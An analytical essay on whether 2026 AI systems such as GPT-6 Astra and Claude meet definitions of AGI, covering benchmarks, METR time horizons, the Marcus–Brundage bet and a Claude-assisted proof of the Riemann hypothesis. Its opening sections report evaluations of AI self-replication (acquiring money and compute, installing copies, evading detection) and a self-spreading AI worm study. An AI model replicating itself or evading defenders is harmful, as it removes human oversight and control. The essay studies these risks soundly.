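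The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. These figures are more than a year old, so the strongest current models may do better.

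A model that can complete each step of replication separately may still fail to replicate. If replication took four steps and a model had an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). It would also have to avoid detection. The tests are simplified versions of the real tasks, and the AI Security Institute considered replication unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being asked.

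According to both studies, installing a working copy is hard for a model by itself. In the Toronto study, people solved much of that problem by writing the routine parts in advance. A high rate of self-copying may therefore be better evidence of a good harness than of a general model.

### From the laboratory to real networks

Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, told TechTarget that real networks are "messy", with old systems, inconsistent settings and security software that make it harder for a worm to spread. He thinks attackers are more likely, in the near term, to use AI to improve particular parts of an attack. Mike Wilkes, head of security at Aikido Security, advises colleagues to take the study seriously but not to panic, since ordinary precautions still work. He also warns that large companies often have the weaknesses the worm relies on, such as neglected devices and bad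 passwords.

The laboratory conditions favoured the worm because every machine had a weakness and could reach every other, and no software was monitoring for intruders. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many secure ones, or survive active defence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably calls the experiment stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation.

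In other ways, the researchers held the worm back. They used a small model from 2025 and deliberately gave the worm no way to hide. An attacker could use a stronger model and give the worm ways to hide, so the results don't set an upper limit on what such a worm could do.

The lack of opponents is probably the most important difference for judging generality. Untidy settings vary between companies, but defenders react to the worm itself. They can study what it does, disconnect machines and set traps, which would test how well it copes with situations that neither it nor its makers had met. The prototype faced no defenders, so its 70 per cent result is weak evidence of how it would do against people trying to stop it.

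## Do the strongest systems of 2026 meet the criteria?

The language model inside the Toronto worm was small and dated from 2025. Much stronger models now exist. Four academics have argued that language models as a class are already generally intelligent, and two executives have said this about one model, GPT-6 Astra.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. Their answer is yes, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

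1. General intelligence is competence in many domains, at more than a superficial level. It can't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no human has either.
2. We judge whether other people have it by what they say and do, so we should judge machines in the same way.
3. The best language models hold conversations, pass exams in many subjects, solve olympiad problems and help with research. In a Turing test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.
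4. So if individual people have general intelligence, the best language models have it too.

Chen and colleagues don't require revolutionary discoveries, since most people never make one. They also don't count slow learning against a model, because an ability that took a lot of data to acquire is still real. Chollet would object, as he thinks the amount of data is a large part of what we should measure.

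The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the first two steps. Briggs quotes Feser's complaint in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* that the four researchers offer no "serious definition of intelligence" and so can't explain how to detect it. Elsewhere, Feser follows Thomas Aquinas, who took intelligence to be the power to grasp concepts, combine them into judgements and reason from one judgement to another. On this view, a machine might give all the right answers without grasping anything, as Block's table of replies does.

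The definition in step 1 is loose, since it sets no minimum number of domains. But we can tell whether a person grasps the concept of a contract only by what she says and does with it. Feser has also argued that no purely material system could grasp concepts at all. If he is right, no test result could count in a machine's favour, and we can't use his criterion to judge whether Astra is any closer to general intelligence than a spam filter.

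Others object to step 3 on empirical grounds. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. A month after the comment appeared, ARC Prize released its games, which come without instructions, and the best model scored about half a per cent on games that many ordinary people could learn in minutes. This was good evidence that the models Chen and colleagues were writing about lacked such flexibility, but it no longer applies to the strongest models, since by September Astra was playing most of the games more efficiently than the human baseline.

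### What did Brockman and Huang claim?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*. OpenAI's launch materials don't claim that Astra is AGI, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out.

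Three days later, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA announced that AGI had arrived. He had said so twice before, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In March he had at least defined AGI, as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Nobody has yet shown that Astra can do this, and Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, calls the idea "a hypothetical". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI trained Astra on NVIDIA's chips. Huang obviously does, but that doesn't make his claim false. The bigger problem is that the claim can't be checked, because this time he gave no definition.

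The consultancy Forrester did give criteria, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester agrees with Huang's conclusion but says his version of it sounds more like marketing than measurement. It classes Astra as an early form of AGI because the system can learn, collaborate and build tools. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Forrester also concedes that Astra's learning lasts only for a session, that its collaboration is unreliable, and that it needs close supervision. Someone who thinks AGI has to work by itself could accept all of these observations and conclude that Astra is not AGI.

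### Which tests has Astra taken?

AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. These range from Turing's imitation game and the coffee test, which are much older than language models, to modern benchmarks.

The clearest direct evidence is ARC Prize's evaluation of Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI also reported its own results, including 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2 per cent, with tools allowed, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

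The evidence on the imitation game and the Lovelace test comes from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test tests whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. Astra is unlikely to be worse at conversation than its predecessors, but a newer model can lose abilities, so the older results are only indirect evidence. AGI Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

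According to Diario TI, the AGI Society concludes that the published evidence doesn't yet justify calling Astra AGI. Diario TI rightly warns against treating a missing test as a failed one. Running all the missing tests might still not settle the question. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, thinks the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

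### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has a more demanding list. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on what AI would be able to do in three years. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. They also agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI systems manage eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if they don't.

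They describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The tasks appear to be listed in that order.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes |
| | Answer searching questions about a new novel |
| | Write obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing anything |
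| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases |
| | Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books |
| | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays |
| | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries |
| | Turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check |

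The systems must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement, and a panel of judges will decide the result. The systems may have some tailoring for each task, using around $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but the tasks shouldn't need ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

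A system that could do every task in the first two groups would score six. To reach eight, it would also have to do at least two tasks from the last group, which hardly anyone could manage. Forrester therefore objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. The objection is fair if eight is the minimum for AGI. But Marcus and Brundage said only that eight would be strong evidence for generality, so a score of six wouldn't be evidence against it.

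In August, before Astra's release, Marcus wrote in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that he would be surprised if it scored even five on the bet's ten tasks. In September, he wrote in a comment reproduced by a physics forum in *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. This is the opinion of one party to the bet, not a ruling by the judges. His September assessment seems harsh on some of the easier tasks, but the bet requires a system to answer questions about novels "reliably", and models that usually answer correctly may still not be reliable enough.

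### Half the time, or four times in five?

Reliability is hard to see in a benchmark score, because a model that succeeds at every easy task and fails at every hard one can have the same average as a model that fails at random. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, separates the two to some extent by measuring how success changes with the length of a task. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have a model attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve to the results:

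probability of success = σ(β × log₂(H / t)).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that the Epoch index uses. H is the model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the value of t at which it succeeds half the time.

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 has a horizon of 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability but only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Both figures probably belong to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, because 12 hours is the published estimate for that model and METR doesn't appear to have published one for Astra.

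If both numbers are right, the curve implies a horizon of about 18 minutes at 90 per cent reliability and about 20 seconds at 99 per cent. The 20-second figure is probably much too low, because a few faulty tasks that nobody could pass would be enough to produce it. Still, a company that can tolerate only one failure in ten would get far less use out of the model than the 12-hour figure suggests.

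People fail at long tasks too. METR bases its task times on the people who finished, so a 12-hour task is one that some skilled person completed in 12 hours, though others may have given up. The fall from 12 hours to 70 minutes therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is less reliable than a professional.

The recent values are also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a March correction that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Few tasks in the set are that long, so the estimate for a very strong model depends on chance results on a handful of them.

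### Work without supervision

The definition in OpenAI's charter requires autonomy as well as skill, so the most relevant tests have a model do a job from start to finish. OpenAI itself has compared Astra with its predecessor on three of these tests.

| Benchmark | What the model does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operates a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks in real software | 53.6% | 59.3% |
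| AutomationBench | Automates workflows with many steps | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Astra also needed about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for Sol. This is rapid progress, but Astra still fails many tasks, particularly on AutomationBench. The scores also don't show how people would do at the same tasks, a comparison the charter's definition requires. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models with professionals in dozens of occupations, but the company reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

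Anecdotes point the same way, though they are limited evidence. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Huxiu mentions that an AI system running a small San Francisco shop by itself lost $62,000 in the first four months. Many new shops lose money, so the loss doesn't prove much. The system also fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without considering the consequences, which is stronger evidence because an ordinary manager would know better.

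### Learning that lasts

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra invented its own notation for objects and moves. Huxiu objects that Astra throws the notation away after each task, so nothing accumulates. Forrester's analysts likewise saw learning only within a session. A harness can store notes, as the Toronto worm's did, but neither account describes a model that gets steadily better at a job over several months, as most new employees do.

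*AGI is Here*, a post on an online forum, argues that we should call today's systems "AGI", even though people often reserve the term for a system with lasting learning, every human sense and a robot body. The post calls them "minimum viable AGI", meaning that they are just general enough for the term to be useful. Its main evidence is that the best models can take on more programming work than the writer would expect of a junior engineer.

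The comparison works for any single week but not for a year. Over a year, the junior engineer would learn how the company's software fits together and why an earlier repair failed, while the model would need to be given that information again, by a person or in a file. Whether that disqualifies the model depends on the definition. Chen and colleagues can accept the limitation because they ask only what a system can do, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues assign a tenth of their ten-domain score to lasting memory.

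### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The argument intensified again on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on one particular line. The zeros of this function are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed.

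Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. There was no version that a person could read like an ordinary proof. According to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*, an early draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he didn't want to publish a "massive unreadable travesty of slop".

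A computer can verify a proof of a theorem that is subtly different from the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and found that they were the same. Dozens of people compiled the code. To guard against malicious code and a bug in any one checker, the volunteers exported the bare proof and ran it through several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as the full statement reprinted in ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) explains. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the announcement, certifies both the statement and the proof as correct.

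unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks on all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checks also cover a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures. Inc. Russia reports that Sutherland had finished by 27 November and that all the main checks succeeded.

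The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November and had not recognised the proof when Inc. Russia's report appeared. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay does not suggest doubt about the proof. The proof is almost certainly correct, but mathematicians have only begun to understand why it works.

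### How much of it was Claude's work?

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi, quotes a letter in which Alpöge divides the credit fairly clearly. Alpöge had the plan of combining two quite different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, Claude proposed how long a certain chain of mathematical transformations should be, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

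Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but denies that it means AGI has arrived, because an AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide the process. This standard is too high. A well-educated adult couldn't have contributed to the proof even with guidance, and mathematicians are no less intelligent for working in pairs. However, the human help does count against the claim that Claude can do this kind of research alone, and it would rule the proof out for the bet's task of making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement.

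Marcus also argues, more convincingly, that the work relied on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines of earlier mathematics, and that a field like medicine has nothing similar. A model can try an idea in mathematics and find out for certain whether it worked, but nobody can check a business plan this way. He compares the proof with Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which didn't lead to much else.

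The comparison is misleading about the model, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude can also write a letter, but it may be right about the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, agrees that the method should extend to whatever we can definitely test. He draws a much more alarming conclusion because he thinks improving AI itself is one of those things. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves open the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

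The same question of who did what arises for most of the year's famous results.

| Result | Who or what produced it | Status at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 scores | Astra, in two harnesses | Measured by ARC Prize |
| Solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | An unreleased OpenAI model, with Astra formalising and checking the proof | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster have since announced a stronger result |
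| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude and Alpöge | Several programs have checked it |
| A new approach to quantum gravity | Astra and the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran | Physicists are still debating it |
| A description of particle physics on a grid of points | Astra and the physicist Nathaniel Craig | Needs further research before anyone can use it |

Together, these results suggest that AI can contribute to the hardest research in mathematics and perhaps in physics. But different systems produced them, so they don't show that any one system can do all of this. AGI Society makes this point about the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI credits to a model more capable than Astra. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also notes that people chose the problems and the starting strategies for November's results.

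Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", has raised his estimate of the chance that it will arrive by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, according to Inc. Russia. He evidently thinks that AGI, by his own definition, is not here yet.

### Musk, LeCun and the teenage driver

Elon Musk reacted to the proof by declaring that superintelligence had arrived. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argued for a similar view in more detail, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He considers the proof the greatest intellectual feat in history, and reasons that a model capable of it is held back in other fields by a lack of knowledge and context, not of "raw intelligence".

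Yann LeCun replied to Musk on 22 November that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He wrote that we still have no car that can drive itself anywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of driving data. He added that we have no robots that come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange and some of the responses. One reader pointed out that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers.

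Musk and Wang judge intelligence by the hardest problem a system has helped to solve. LeCun judges it by how quickly a system learns and whether it can cope with the physical world, much as he did when he proposed superhuman adaptable intelligence. Each side could accept all of the other's facts and still disagree. On Morris and colleagues' scale, a superhuman *general* system must outperform every human at most of a wide range of tasks, so one proof, however great, doesn't establish what Musk says it does.

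LeCun's examples also leave open whether Claude could learn to drive. The first reader makes a good point about the teenager, because by Chollet's measure we have to count what she already knew about roads, objects and other people before her first lesson. The second reader's point is weaker, since the cars now in service work only in certain areas, while LeCun was asking for one that could drive wherever a person can. But those cars run on specialised software, so their limits show only that the industry hasn't solved driving. To test Claude, someone would have to connect the model that worked on the Riemann hypothesis to a car or a household robot and count the hours of practice it needs.

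Even a poor result would matter only under some definitions. Chen and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues and the Marcus–Brundage bet all leave out physical skill, so a model that failed every driving lesson could still qualify under them. It couldn't pass the coffee test, though, and it might not meet OpenAI's definition.
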